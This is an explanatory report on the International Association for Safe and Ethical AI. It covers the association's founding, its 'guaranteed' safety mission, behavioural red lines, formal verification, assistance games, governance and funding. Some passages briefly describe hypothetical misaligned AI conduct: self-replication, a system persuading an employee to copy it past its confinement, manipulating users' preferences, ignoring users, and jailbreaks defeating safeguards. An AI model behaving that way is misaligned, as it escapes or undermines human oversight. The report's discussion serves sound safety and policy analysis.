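# The Mission and Aims of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

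## How IASEAI came about and how it states its mission

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit membership association incorporated in November 2024. Its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a coauthor of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The association has held two conferences in Paris. It also develops policy proposals, promotes research and works on public understanding of AI. Its mission is to make sure that AI systems operate safely and ethically. A stronger version of the mission statement, also in circulation, says that systems are "guaranteed" to do so.

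### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Researchers were organising around AI safety a decade before IASEAI existed. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed, and that a second conference, at Asilomar in California, produced a set of principles in 2017 that several thousand researchers signed.

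In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, 28 signatories, including the United States and China, agreed in the summit's declaration that AI "poses significant risks". A second meeting followed in Seoul in May 2024, and a third was due in Paris in February 2025. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* describes the process as aiming for a framework that governments and AI developers could use to assess safety.

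The fullest account of what came next is from CDAC Network, a humanitarian network that has joined IASEAI as an affiliate. It is an insider's account, because the network's director sits on IASEAI's Council, the appointed body that develops its policies. According to the network, cooperation between governments lost momentum after Bletchley, and in May 2024 a steering committee led by Russell met to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". Civil society usually means organisations outside government and business. The Bletchley process included governments and the companies whose products they wanted to assess, but the founders thought everyone else lacked an organised voice.

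Whether cooperation had stalled by May 2024 is debatable. Brookings judged that the Seoul summit that month gave the process momentum, although talks on AI between the United States and the European Union were on hold until the American election. The clearer break came at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the pledges, as Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reported, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that overregulation could "strangle" AI. Russell has dated the turn to about the same time. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an unsigned summary of a January 2026 webinar for members, he described AI safety as a bipartisan concern in the United States until the 2024 election, when venture capitalists pressed for deregulation and won over first Donald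 Trump and then the Republican party. If that chronology is right, the committee began work before the worst of the stall.

The only available list of the committee is second-hand and undated. It appears in Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article. The list has fourteen people besides Russell, including Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, and Kate Crawford, who writes on AI and society. It also includes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The founders therefore used "civil society" loosely from early on, since they included people who work for technology companies.

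The association incorporated in November 2024. It held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, at the headquarters of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) listed the OECD secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, among the speakers, along with the Nobel laureates Maria Ressa, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton. The programme had more than 40 talks. CDAC Network puts attendance in the thousands, which probably includes the livestream audience. On the last day the association issued a ten-point call to action to lawmakers, academics and the public.

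The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that sent a representative, praised the discussions but pointed out that most attendees were already committed to AI safety. The sceptics were at the summit the following week. A second conference took place in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026. According to DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI*, researchers from the German institute ran a workshop there on working across disciplines.

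### Two communities and one name

That workshop faced a long-standing divide between "AI safety" and "AI ethics", two research communities that grew up largely apart even though their names sound nearly synonymous.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. From the mid-2010s, researchers turned that worry into technical work on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. AI ethics came out of a longer tradition of studying how algorithms affect society, and it gained momentum once systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm. Its researchers wrote about fairness, privacy and accountability, with a focus on the people affected. They had their own conferences, FAccT and AIES, which both began in 2018.

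AI safety and AI ethics researchers worked on different problems, and they also criticised each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the complaints on each side. Critics of AI safety argue that a preoccupation with unlikely future catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people are suffering now. The engineering complaint about AI ethics is that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right but still give a developer nothing definite to build or test.

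Two studies have tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties linked authors from the same field. The separation is more social than intellectual, though, since 51% of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

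In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score the content of 3,536 papers on how directly their authors addressed the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" and only 59 papers as "critical bridging", in which authors address the disagreements and still build common ground. The label "disengagement" is harsher than the measurement supports, because they define it as a deliberate refusal to engage but apply it to any paper with low scores on both scales, including a narrow technical paper whose authors had no occasion to mention the other field. Only 32 papers were outright hostile, most of them from the ethics side.

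Given this history, IASEAI declared an aim by putting "safe" and "ethical" in its name. It treats the two as a single job and asks both communities to do it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count its launch among existing efforts to bridge the two communities, and Roytburg and Miller write that it is designed to fill precisely this gap. Neither pair is entirely independent of IASEAI, since Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to its community and Kasirzadeh had moderated a panel at its first conference.

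Roytburg and Miller also noticed that IASEAI's call for papers still tended to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the risk of such separation "compartmentalized coexistence", where two groups share a venue but talk past each other. The evidence so far is that both groups at least attend. Bo and colleagues recruited survey respondents mainly through the 2026 conference because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it draws a substantial technical safety community. Of their 93 respondents, 32 did technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative. They also recruited through other channels, so these figures are not a count of conference attendees. The technical researchers collaborated least across disciplines.

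### The mission in its published wordings

The association's funder and partners have published its mission in slightly different words. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, states it on two grant pages, both titled *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025, 2026). The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) included a version in the notice of its affiliation with the association. Purdue University gives another on an undated partner page, *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*.

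| Published by | Date | What the association is to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | February 2025 and July 2026 | that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically" |
| Renaissance Numérique | November 2025 | that they "operate safely and ethically, for the benefit of all humanity" |
| Purdue University | undated | that they "operate safely and ethically, benefiting all of humanity" |

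The wording with "guaranteed" appeared in print before the milder version and again eight months after it, so the association did not simply start with the stronger wording and later soften it. *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account of the first conference from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, quotes the same phrase as IASEAI's mission, so the wording did not originate with the funder. However, the Future of Life Institute's two pages have identical text, so the 2026 page may only be a copy of the earlier one and is weak evidence of which version the association now prefers.

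All these descriptions open with the same statement of purpose, that the association exists to address the "risks and opportunities" of rapid advances in AI. This doesn't commit IASEAI to any result, but the mention of opportunities distinguishes it from a campaign against the technology. Russell's own rhetoric is starker. According to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, he opened the first conference by offering humanity two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and one with no AI at all, and added that the world was pursuing neither. No version of the association's mission adopts a future without AI as a goal.

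"Guaranteed" is the most important word in the mission. Without it, a system that ran for ten years and harmed nobody would have operated safely, even if its makers were merely lucky. On the natural reading, the word means that a clean record is not enough and that someone must have shown in advance that the system would behave. None of the published wordings defines the term or specifies who must give the guarantee and who decides whether it is good enough. The closest thing to an explanation comes from Russell. According to Stellar Moments, he argued in the January 2026 webinar that developers should prove safety before deployment and that the tolerable level of risk should depend on the harm.

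The mission of AAAI, a scientific society for AI research founded in 1979, is to "advance and integrate safe and responsible AI to benefit society". A society can do that gradually, and each good paper contributes. IASEAI's mission is different because it calls for a guarantee, which a system either has or lacks.

The word "guaranteed" also fits Russell's research. In *Progress Report* (2023), he and the staff of his Berkeley centre wrote that its objective was to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he wrote of AI that is "provably safe" when describing his fellowship project. The mission statement was issued under his presidency, so it probably doesn't use "guaranteed" merely for emphasis.

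The guarantee is unusual because it covers "ethically" as well as "safely". Safety researchers have traditionally sought technical guarantees, as Roytburg and Miller observe, while ethics researchers bring normative commitments. Joining the two in one sentence is open to the engineers' complaint about justice and inclusivity, because nobody can guarantee an unspecified property.

The remaining wordings drop the guarantee and add a beneficiary, all of humanity. A system that did nothing could satisfy the "guaranteed" version, and so could one that served a few rich customers without fault. To benefit all of humanity, AI has to do some good, including for people who never bought the product. That promise is much broader but also much vaguer, with no indication of how anyone would tell whether it had been kept. "For the benefit of" could describe an intention, while "benefiting" sounds a little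 more like a result, but nothing suggests that the association chose between them with that in mind.

The versions are compatible, since an association could want both guarantees that AI will operate safely and ethically and benefits that reach everyone. Still, a supporter who has seen only the milder version could reasonably think that IASEAI wants well-behaved AI, without realising that it may also want proof of this beforehand.

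### A dual strategy and four pillars

CDAC Network describes IASEAI as pursuing its mission through a "dual strategy" of developing the technical foundations for provably safe and ethical AI and applying political pressure for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation.

Technical research and regulation depend on each other. Russell told members in January 2026 that companies respond to any proposed limit on risk by saying they do not know how to comply. As long as that is true, a law that requires guarantees will either go unenforced or keep products off the market, so technical research is needed to make compliance possible. But research alone would not change much. A company that can already sell its systems without a guarantee has little reason to pay for one, and self-regulation leaves the choice with the company. The Center for AI Policy similarly concluded from the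 first conference that voluntary commitments had proved insufficient.

The association divides its work into four pillars: community, research, policy and education. Research and policy correspond to the two halves of the strategy. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the webinar, the research pillar focuses on mathematical frameworks that could support guarantees about AI systems' behavior, particularly on how to specify formally what users want. The policy pillar had the most detailed list of priorities for 2026, including a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine and limits on autonomous weapons. The Council chose its goals for the four pillars by narrowing down about 50 proposals.

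The community pillar is about recruiting members and getting them to take part, and the education pillar is about helping the public understand the risks. Russell thinks most people already lean towards caution about AI but have no organised way to influence policy, whereas the technology companies have enormous capital behind them. He wants the association to give these people a voice in policy.

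## What "safe" and "ethical" mean in its usage

IASEAI does not appear to have published a formal definition of "safe" or "ethical". The closest thing to a definition is a policy priority for 2026, which Stellar Moments lists as behavioural red lines with proof of compliance before deployment. A behavioural red line is a specific thing an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without permission. Almost all more precise statements come from Russell, who sometimes speaks for the association and sometimes for himself.

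Russell has a reason for not defining "safe". In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk he gave four months before the association incorporated, he called safety "too general a property to define" because it depends on context and culture. He concluded that regulators should demand proof of narrower properties. If he is right, nobody can literally guarantee that an AI system will "operate safely", as the stronger mission statement asks. A developer could guarantee only that the system will avoid particular harms, and "safe" would cover only those harms.

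Speaking for IASEAI in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell mentioned both psychological damage to the next generation and the complete loss of human control, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). So the association uses "safe" to cover both everyday harms and the end of humanity.

### A harm, a limit and a proof

Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Before releasing a system, its developer would then have to provide a safety guarantee, which means showing that the chance of each harm stays below the government's limit.

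At the January 2026 webinar for members, according to Stellar Moments, he suggested that people might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month, but would tolerate human extinction only at about one chance in 100 million per year. That makes the limit on extinction more than a billion times stricter. He had used the same extinction figure in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for the case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him there as saying that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like.

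At the webinar he contrasted this limit of 0.00000001 with a 20% risk of extinction, which would make AI 20 million times more dangerous than it should be. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that at a conference in Munich the same month, he used a risk of one in ten, which some chief executives acknowledge, and put the gap at a factor of 10 million.

Both comparisons set a yearly limit against an estimate with no stated period. If the 20% covers a whole century, the risk is about 0.22% a year, and the gap shrinks but is still a factor of roughly 220,000. At one chance in 100 million a year, the total risk would take about 22 million years to reach 20%.

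The estimate itself is much less certain than the arithmetic. Russell testified that he could not say where the widely quoted figures came from, and that a reliable figure is hard to produce partly because nobody understands how the systems work. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess and thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely.

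A sceptic can reasonably reject the figure of 20 million on these grounds. But a developer who has to meet the limit can't show that the risk is below one in 100 million if nobody can estimate it.

A bigger gap is that the scheme doesn't say how to divide either limit among systems or developers. If "once a month" applies to each copy of a system, a million copies could impersonate people 12 million times a year and still comply. The limit on extinction has to cover all AI systems together, since the asteroid risk it is based on applies to humanity as a whole. A hundred developers with equal shares would each have to stay below a risk of one in 10 billion.

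In 2023, Russell proposed that governments remove an offending system from the market and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue (Fortune, 2023). He expected the threat to make companies design their systems more carefully. By 2026 he was telling members that approval before deployment should replace fines after harm, and he compared AI to a building that cannot open until it passes inspection. The case for prior approval is very strong for extinction, because no regulator would survive to impose a fine. It is weaker for impersonation, where a regulator could punish the first offences and still prevent most of the damage.

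### Behavioural red lines

The most careful account of red lines is the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Russell and eight other members of the forum's council on the future of AI. IASEAI later made red lines a priority, though the paper is not an IASEAI document.

The contributors distinguish red lines for AI behaviour from bans on human uses of AI. A ban on a use limits what people may do with a system, as when the EU's AI Act restricts video surveillance. A behavioural red line limits what the system itself may do, whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent must not spy on people through a webcam, even if spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. Governments usually enforce rules on human conduct by punishing violations, but with technology they can also impose design requirements in advance.

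The article discusses nine possible red lines. An AI system must not:

- copy itself autonomously
- break into computer systems
- advise on weapons of mass destruction
- physically attack people, with a possible exception for lawful military uses
- impersonate a human
- defame real people
- conduct unauthorised surveillance
- disclose private information
- discriminate.

The contributors stress that they are not recommending all nine as law. They think a good red line is clear enough to measure, forbids something almost everyone finds seriously unacceptable, and applies the same way in every place and period. It should also be hard to satisfy with a simple filter on the system's output, since part of the purpose is to force better engineering.

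Several of the nine fall short by this standard. Defamation law and the groups protected by discrimination law differ between countries. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because the same answer may be useless to one person and decisive for another, depending on what they already know and intend. This last difficulty affects IASEAI directly, because its priorities give advice on bioweapons as an example, along with self-replication and impersonation. Advice on bioweapons is probably the most urgent of the three, and it is also the hardest to define.

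*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post on the OECD's AI blog, describes a way to make a vague red line more precise. Policymakers first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The post applies this method to "power-seeking". The term might cover a persuasive answer to a question, or acquiring more computing power for a harmless task, so the post suggests a narrower definition, an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. Even that would cover a system that installs a useful program at its user's request. Self-replication is easier to define because it depends only on whether a copy exists.

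A rule that a system must "never" do something is compatible with a tolerance of once a month if the red line is the rule and the limit is the failure rate that engineers have to design for. Similarly, an aeroplane must never lose a wing, but no regulator can demand that the probability be exactly zero.

### Whether anyone can give the guarantee

The main objection is that nobody knows how to prove such things about the large neural networks behind current AI systems. Supporters of red lines concede this. The OECD blog post says that developers of large language models "probably" cannot show that their systems will stay within a red line. Developers cannot trace why a model produces a given output, so they have no basis for a confident estimate. Better understanding might also reveal that the models have undesirable goals. The models learn by imitating human writing, and Russell argued in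 his 2024 talk that a system that imitates people is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. His example was a chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it.

Testing can replace understanding only when the limit on failures is loose. If failures occur at random, a system must run without one for about three times the permitted average interval between failures to give 95% confidence, by standard statistics, that it meets the limit. The table applies this rule to Russell's two limits for AI and to the one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown that, he said in Munich, people accept.

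| Harm | Limit | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a human | once a month | 3 months |
| Nuclear meltdown | 1 in a million per year | 3 million years |
| Human extinction from AI | 1 in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

A developer could therefore test for impersonation, at least in principle, but could never wait long enough to show that a system meets the limit on extinction. Nuclear engineers face the same problem and solve it by using what they know about how a reactor's parts fail to calculate how likely the failures are to coincide. A developer of a neural network has no comparable list of parts. Even the three-month test is optimistic, because failures of AI systems are not all random. People search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a system's safeguards, and a system that behaved well for three months may fail once someone finds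 one.

Russell replies that the objection shows a fault in how companies build AI, not in the requirement. He compares the situation to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. When the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the breeders say they can't provide any because they don't know how the birds work. Meanwhile, the birds keep eating passengers. Nobody would conclude that the regulator should drop the requirement. The OECD blog post likewise argues that the necessary level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself from, not on what developers can achieve.

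This is a good answer to the claim that the requirement is unreasonable, but it does not show that anyone can meet the requirement by building AI differently. Russell's comparison with medicines can also be used against his argument, since regulators have approved drugs based on clinical trials before anyone understood how they worked. Not understanding the mechanism is a decisive objection only when the tolerable risk is too small for trials to measure. The reply is therefore strongest for extinction and rather weak for lesser harms.

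IASEAI's stated priority is "proof of compliance", which could mean any of several standards. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings of leading scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard but also allows a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A company might be able to show empirically that its system complies with some red lines today, but requiring mathematical proof would keep every current chatbot off the market.

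*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, sets out a route to the mathematical version that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. For self-replication, the model might describe the computers the system can reach, and the specification would forbid unapproved copies of the system's files on them.

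The obvious criticism is that a proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. A verifier might prove that a system cannot copy itself across a network, but the system could still persuade an employee to make the copy if the model left out employees. A proof about bioweapons advice would need a model of what a stranger knows, owns and intends. Nobody has such a model, and it is hard to see how anyone would check its accuracy.

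Engineers can prove some properties of ordinary software because its source code specifies its steps and "no memory errors" has an exact meaning. A neural network's behaviour arises from billions of numbers, and no one can yet express "does not impersonate a human" as a statement about those numbers.

Formal proof could still help with the software around a network. If engineers could prove that the program confining a model never lets it send its own files to another machine, they would have part of a guarantee against self-replication without having to understand the model. No similar guarantee is available for a red line about what the model tells people.

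In the 2024 talk, Russell called for building AI systems that are safe by construction instead of trying to make existing ones safe, which he compared to making an alien spaceship safe after it lands. One of his candidates is AI that researchers assemble from components they understand. Another is a "formal oracle", which only chooses the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He expected oracles to be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable.

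### Fairness and uncertain preferences

People disagree about what "ethical" requires. A member at the January 2026 webinar asked how AI could align with values that differ between cultures, and Russell gave the example of life insurance. Some countries allow insurers to charge a man and a woman of the same age and health different prices, and others don't. A system trained mostly on American or Western data could therefore be wrong for people elsewhere. The EU's AI Act requires representative data, but Stellar Moments quotes Russell as saying he doesn't think "anyone knows what that means".

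He does not want developers to settle such questions by programming one set of values into AI. Before IASEAI was founded, he proposed that an AI system should act in people's interests while remaining uncertain about what those interests are. It would learn about them from observation and defer to human judgment in the meantime. The association does not appear to have adopted this proposal.

Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises Russell's presentation of the theory at Oxford in February 2025. In the theory, at least one human and one machine play an "assistance game". Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it. The machine therefore has a reason to ask permission and to let the human switch it off.

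Suppose, for example, that a machine is considering an action with a 70% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 30% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 7 minus 3, or 4 points on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the machine asks first, and the user approves the action only if it is good, the average rises to 7. The extra 3 points come from the machine's uncertainty, since a machine that was already sure the action was good would gain nothing by asking.

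The result depends on the user's judgment. If users gave the wrong answer more than 30% of the time, the machine in this example would calculate that ignoring them was better. Russell listed people's imperfect rationality among the unsolved problems, and he admitted in 2024 that machines of this kind were not yet ready to replace ChatGPT. He also worries that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them into wanting something easier to provide.

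More importantly for the meaning of "ethical", uncertainty can help a machine find out what people want, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between them. A machine could learn with perfect accuracy that half a country wants equal insurance prices and half does not, and it would still have to set a price. According to Cheng, Russell himself asked whether a system should follow the preferences of its designer, its user, everybody or some weighted combination, and how much future generations should count. He left these questions open.

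Russell told members that he worries less about cultural disagreement than about one company or country building its values into the dominant AI systems. He regards that as cultural imperialism no matter whose values they are. Making a machine deferential offers only limited protection against this, because someone must decide whom it defers to, and the company that builds it is well placed to do so.

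"Ethical" therefore remains much less specified than "safe". Russell's account of safety gives developers a harm to avoid and a limit to meet, and requires them to prove they have met it, even if nobody can yet do so. His account of ethics sets no acceptable rate of unfairness and no test that a system could pass. Some of IASEAI's priorities turn ethical concerns into definite rules, such as the right to know whether one is dealing with a machine. Discrimination is harder to turn into a red line because red lines are supposed to apply everywhere, while discrimination law varies by country. A regulator could instead require proof that a system follows the discrimination law of the country where it operates. Compliance could then be tested, but in a country with unjust laws the rule would require systems to act unjustly.

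## Whom it brings together and what it undertakes to do

IASEAI aims to connect experts from academia, policy groups, civil society and industry, according to descriptions published by Renaissance Numérique and Purdue University. Its first conference was also open to journalists and government officials, but only by invitation. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes the event as free, with places for people who submitted a statement of interest or proposed a talk or poster.

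None of these descriptions includes the general public, although Russell wants the association to speak for it. The obvious way for someone outside these fields to take part is to join as an individual member.

### Members and affiliates

Individuals join IASEAI as members, and organisations join as affiliates. Three sources give figures, the least reliable of which is Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)*, an undated machine-written summary of a video.

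| Source | Date | Members | Affiliates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAC Network | undated | more than 2,000 | no figure | "across the world" |
| Stellar Moments | January 2026 | no figure | 136 | over 100 countries |
| Summify | undated | several thousand | over 120 | dozens of countries |

The totals are compatible because the 2,000 are people and the 136 are organisations. Two of the three sources are undated, so the three together don't show how fast the association is growing.

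The figure of 100 countries is harder to believe, because 136 affiliates could come from more than 100 countries only if at least 66 of those countries had exactly one affiliate each. The figure probably refers to the countries where individual members live. For comparison, more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the 2026 conference, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

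Affiliates join for different reasons. Renaissance Numérique presented joining as a continuation of its work on AI literacy and on civil society's role in international governance. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that had taken part in the first conference, reported that IASEAI had invited it to join and pointed to its own long record on autonomous weapons. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI described IASEAI as a group of organisations committed to "research, collaboration and dialogue". None of the three mentioned guarantees or proof before deployment. The number of affiliates is therefore poor evidence of how many organisations support IASEAI's more demanding proposals.

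Stellar Moments reports that IASEAI's 2026 priority on autonomous weapons may include a binding principle for individual members, similar to the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. If IASEAI adopted such a principle, it could presumably expel a member who broke it, but it could not stop that person from working on weapons, since engineers don't need its approval to practise.

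### The Council and the example of CDAC Network

IASEAI has members and affiliates, but its Council, which has committees and working groups, is responsible for policy. No public account of the association mentions an election to the Council or explains who appoints Council members. This matters because IASEAI presents itself as a voice for people who lack one, and if members cannot vote, they have little control over what the association tells governments on their behalf.

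The leadership was still provisional in January 2026, so the arrangements may change. Russell was president *pro tempore* (for the time being), and Mark Nitzberg, who also works at Berkeley, was interim executive director.

CDAC Network, which works on communication with people caught up in disasters and conflicts, is the best available example of how an outside organisation can gain influence. It took part in IASEAI's first conference and later became an affiliate, which it says connects it to researchers, policymakers and other civil society groups. IASEAI also appointed CDAC's executive director, Helen McElhinney, to its first Council.

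Affiliation probably doesn't bring a seat automatically, because Renaissance Numérique, ICT4Peace and the Oxford institute announced no such appointment when they joined.

McElhinney sits on the Council's Community Committee. The other members that CDAC names are:

- Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets
- Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body
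- Francesca Rossi of IBM
- Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance.

McElhinney also chairs a working group on transparency and people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them. The right to know is one of the association's policy priorities, so her two roles span the community and policy pillars. The committees seem to correspond to the pillars, while working groups take up particular subjects.

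CDAC has a stake in this subject because it is preparing its own SAFE AI Framework, which McElhinney helped to found, and it calls the right to know a fundamental part of it. Her experience is useful to IASEAI because humanitarian agencies deal with people who have little power to challenge a decision. A family excluded from food aid by an algorithm can hardly contest the decision without knowing that an algorithm was involved. But because McElhinney has already helped to design one framework, she may, as chair, steer the association towards the same answer. The working group does not appear to have published any proposals yet, so there is no way to tell whether this has happened.

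### What the association has delivered

Besides its conferences, IASEAI has published a volume of research and held a webinar, but its regional chapters and its work with the wider public are much less developed.

| Undertaking | Pillar | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting members and affiliates | Community | Delivered and continuing | More than 2,000 members and 136 affiliates |
| Regional chapters | Community | Reported as under way | Part of the plans in January 2026, but no chapter is known to have opened |
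| Peer-reviewed proceedings | Research | Delivered | 58 items online, with papers dated July 2026 |
| Support for technical and sociotechnical research | Research | Under way | Conference places and publication, but no known research grants |
| Awards | Research | Announced | No known prize or winner |
| Webinars | Education and community | Begun | A first question-and-answer session on 29 January 2026 |
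| Wider public education | Education | Announced | No known course, campaign or teaching material |

The proceedings are the most substantial of these. The IASEAI template shows that authors who wanted to present at the 2026 conference submitted their papers without their names, so that reviewers could not easily tell whose work they were judging. Once the association had accepted a paper, its authors sent the final version to AAAI Press, AAAI's publishing arm. Editors there checked the format but did not review the science again. They also registered a permanent identifier, which makes the paper easier to find and cite.

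AAAI Press allowed ten pages of content, plus references, and published no appendices, so authors had to post longer technical material elsewhere. The limit is awkward for an association that wants proofs of safety, because a full proof can easily be longer than the argument it supports.

*Proceedings of IASEAI Conference* covers both AI safety and AI ethics. Judging by their titles, about half of the first 25 papers listed are technical, including one on why a model's safeguards weaken during further training. Others deal with legal protection under the EU's AI Act, the use of AI in mental health support, and whether AI companies' environmental policies match their actual impact. The volume also includes Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between safety and ethics.

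Only two of these 25 titles clearly indicate mathematical guarantees. One paper concerns "provably optimal" learning under a safety filter, which stops a system from taking dangerous actions while it learns. The other uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a system can reveal about any one person in its data. The other papers may well contain proofs that their titles don't mention. Still, the volume looks more like a broad survey of responsible AI than a programme directed at the association's research priority of mathematical guarantees.

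GRACE, a system researchers presented at the same conference, comes closer to combining the two halves of the mission. According to DFKI, it separates the question of what an AI agent may do from that of what would work best. A "moral module" determines which actions are permissible, using logical rules it learns from the feedback of a "moral instructor", usually a human. A "decision module" then lets the agent choose the most effective of the permitted actions, while a "guardian" monitors whether the agent follows the rules. The researchers used an AI therapy assistant as their example.

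This design gives "ethical" a more definite meaning, because engineers can check an agent's actions against explicit rules. But a therapy assistant taught by a careless or prejudiced instructor could follow every rule it learned and still treat patients badly.

GRACE is also an example of the support the association seems to give research. IASEAI gave the researchers an audience and let some of them help run a workshop on human oversight of AI with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford. There is no sign that it paid for the research. Such support costs little and can help people from different fields meet, but a researcher who needs three years of funding to work on safety guarantees would have to find it elsewhere.

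The association has produced less under its education pillar. In the January 2026 webinar, which lasted an hour and 42 minutes, members asked Russell about subjects from liability to jobs. But members of an AI safety association probably need less persuading than the public that AI carries risks.

At the webinar, Russell said that students and even senior scientists were handing their writing and proofs to AI without noticing that the results were often worthless. He compared this to watching a robot practise free throws and expecting to become a good basketball player. One of his Berkeley colleagues requires students to use a language model for their essays, gives zero for unedited output, and marks them on how much they improve it. Russell was not describing an IASEAI programme, but the association could promote methods like this, or draw on affiliates such as Renaissance Numérique, which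 published a report on AI literacy a month before it joined.

### Money and independence

According to Stellar Moments, IASEAI runs entirely on volunteers and does not accept corporate gifts, to stay independent of the large technology companies. The Future of Life Institute has recommended two grants to it, of $1.85 million in February 2025 and $1.95 million in July 2026. Both are for general support and are not tied to a particular project.

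The grants do not break the rule, because the institute is a nonprofit, not a company. But they make "runs entirely on volunteers" harder to interpret. The phrase may mean that Russell, the Council and the organisers work unpaid, while the grants cover costs such as free conferences. No public description of the association covers how it spends the money or what share of its income comes from the institute.

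A ban on corporate gifts has a real benefit. A technology company cannot threaten to withdraw a donation because it dislikes a policy proposal, if it never made one. But the ban leaves several other routes to influence open:

- A foundation with its own views on AI policy can become the main funder.
- A wealthy individual can donate money made from technology shares.
- A company can join as an affiliate, since CDAC says that the affiliates include industry.
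- An employee of a technology company can sit on the Council.

It is also unclear whether "gifts" includes conference sponsorship or any fees that corporate affiliates might pay. Fathom, an American nonprofit that reproduced part of the Forbes article on its website, states its own policy more precisely. It takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI laboratories, or from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern". Even this wording would allow a technology billionaire to donate as an individual.

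The Future of Life Institute, which funds IASEAI, is the most obvious test of the association's independence. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, is listed as a member of IASEAI's founding steering committee. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it presumably funds the association because the two already share many aims. There is no evidence that it has dictated any policy, but if it provides most of the budget, the Council would have good reason to hesitate before taking a position the institute strongly opposed. IASEAI can reasonably claim to be independent of corporate donors, but it would need more evidence to claim independence from all its donors, starting with a published list of them.

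Stellar Moments calls the association's independence its greatest strength but also its clearest vulnerability, because it refuses corporate money and so cannot match the companies' lobbying. The grants help with this, but they also make the association more dependent on philanthropy.

The presence of company employees raises a different problem. Rossi works for IBM, which sells AI systems, and Luccioni and Mitchell work for a company that distributes other developers' models. A rule requiring proof of safety before deployment could impose costs on both employers. This could affect their employees' judgment even without bribery, since people often find it easier to see the practical difficulties in a rule that would hurt their own organisation.

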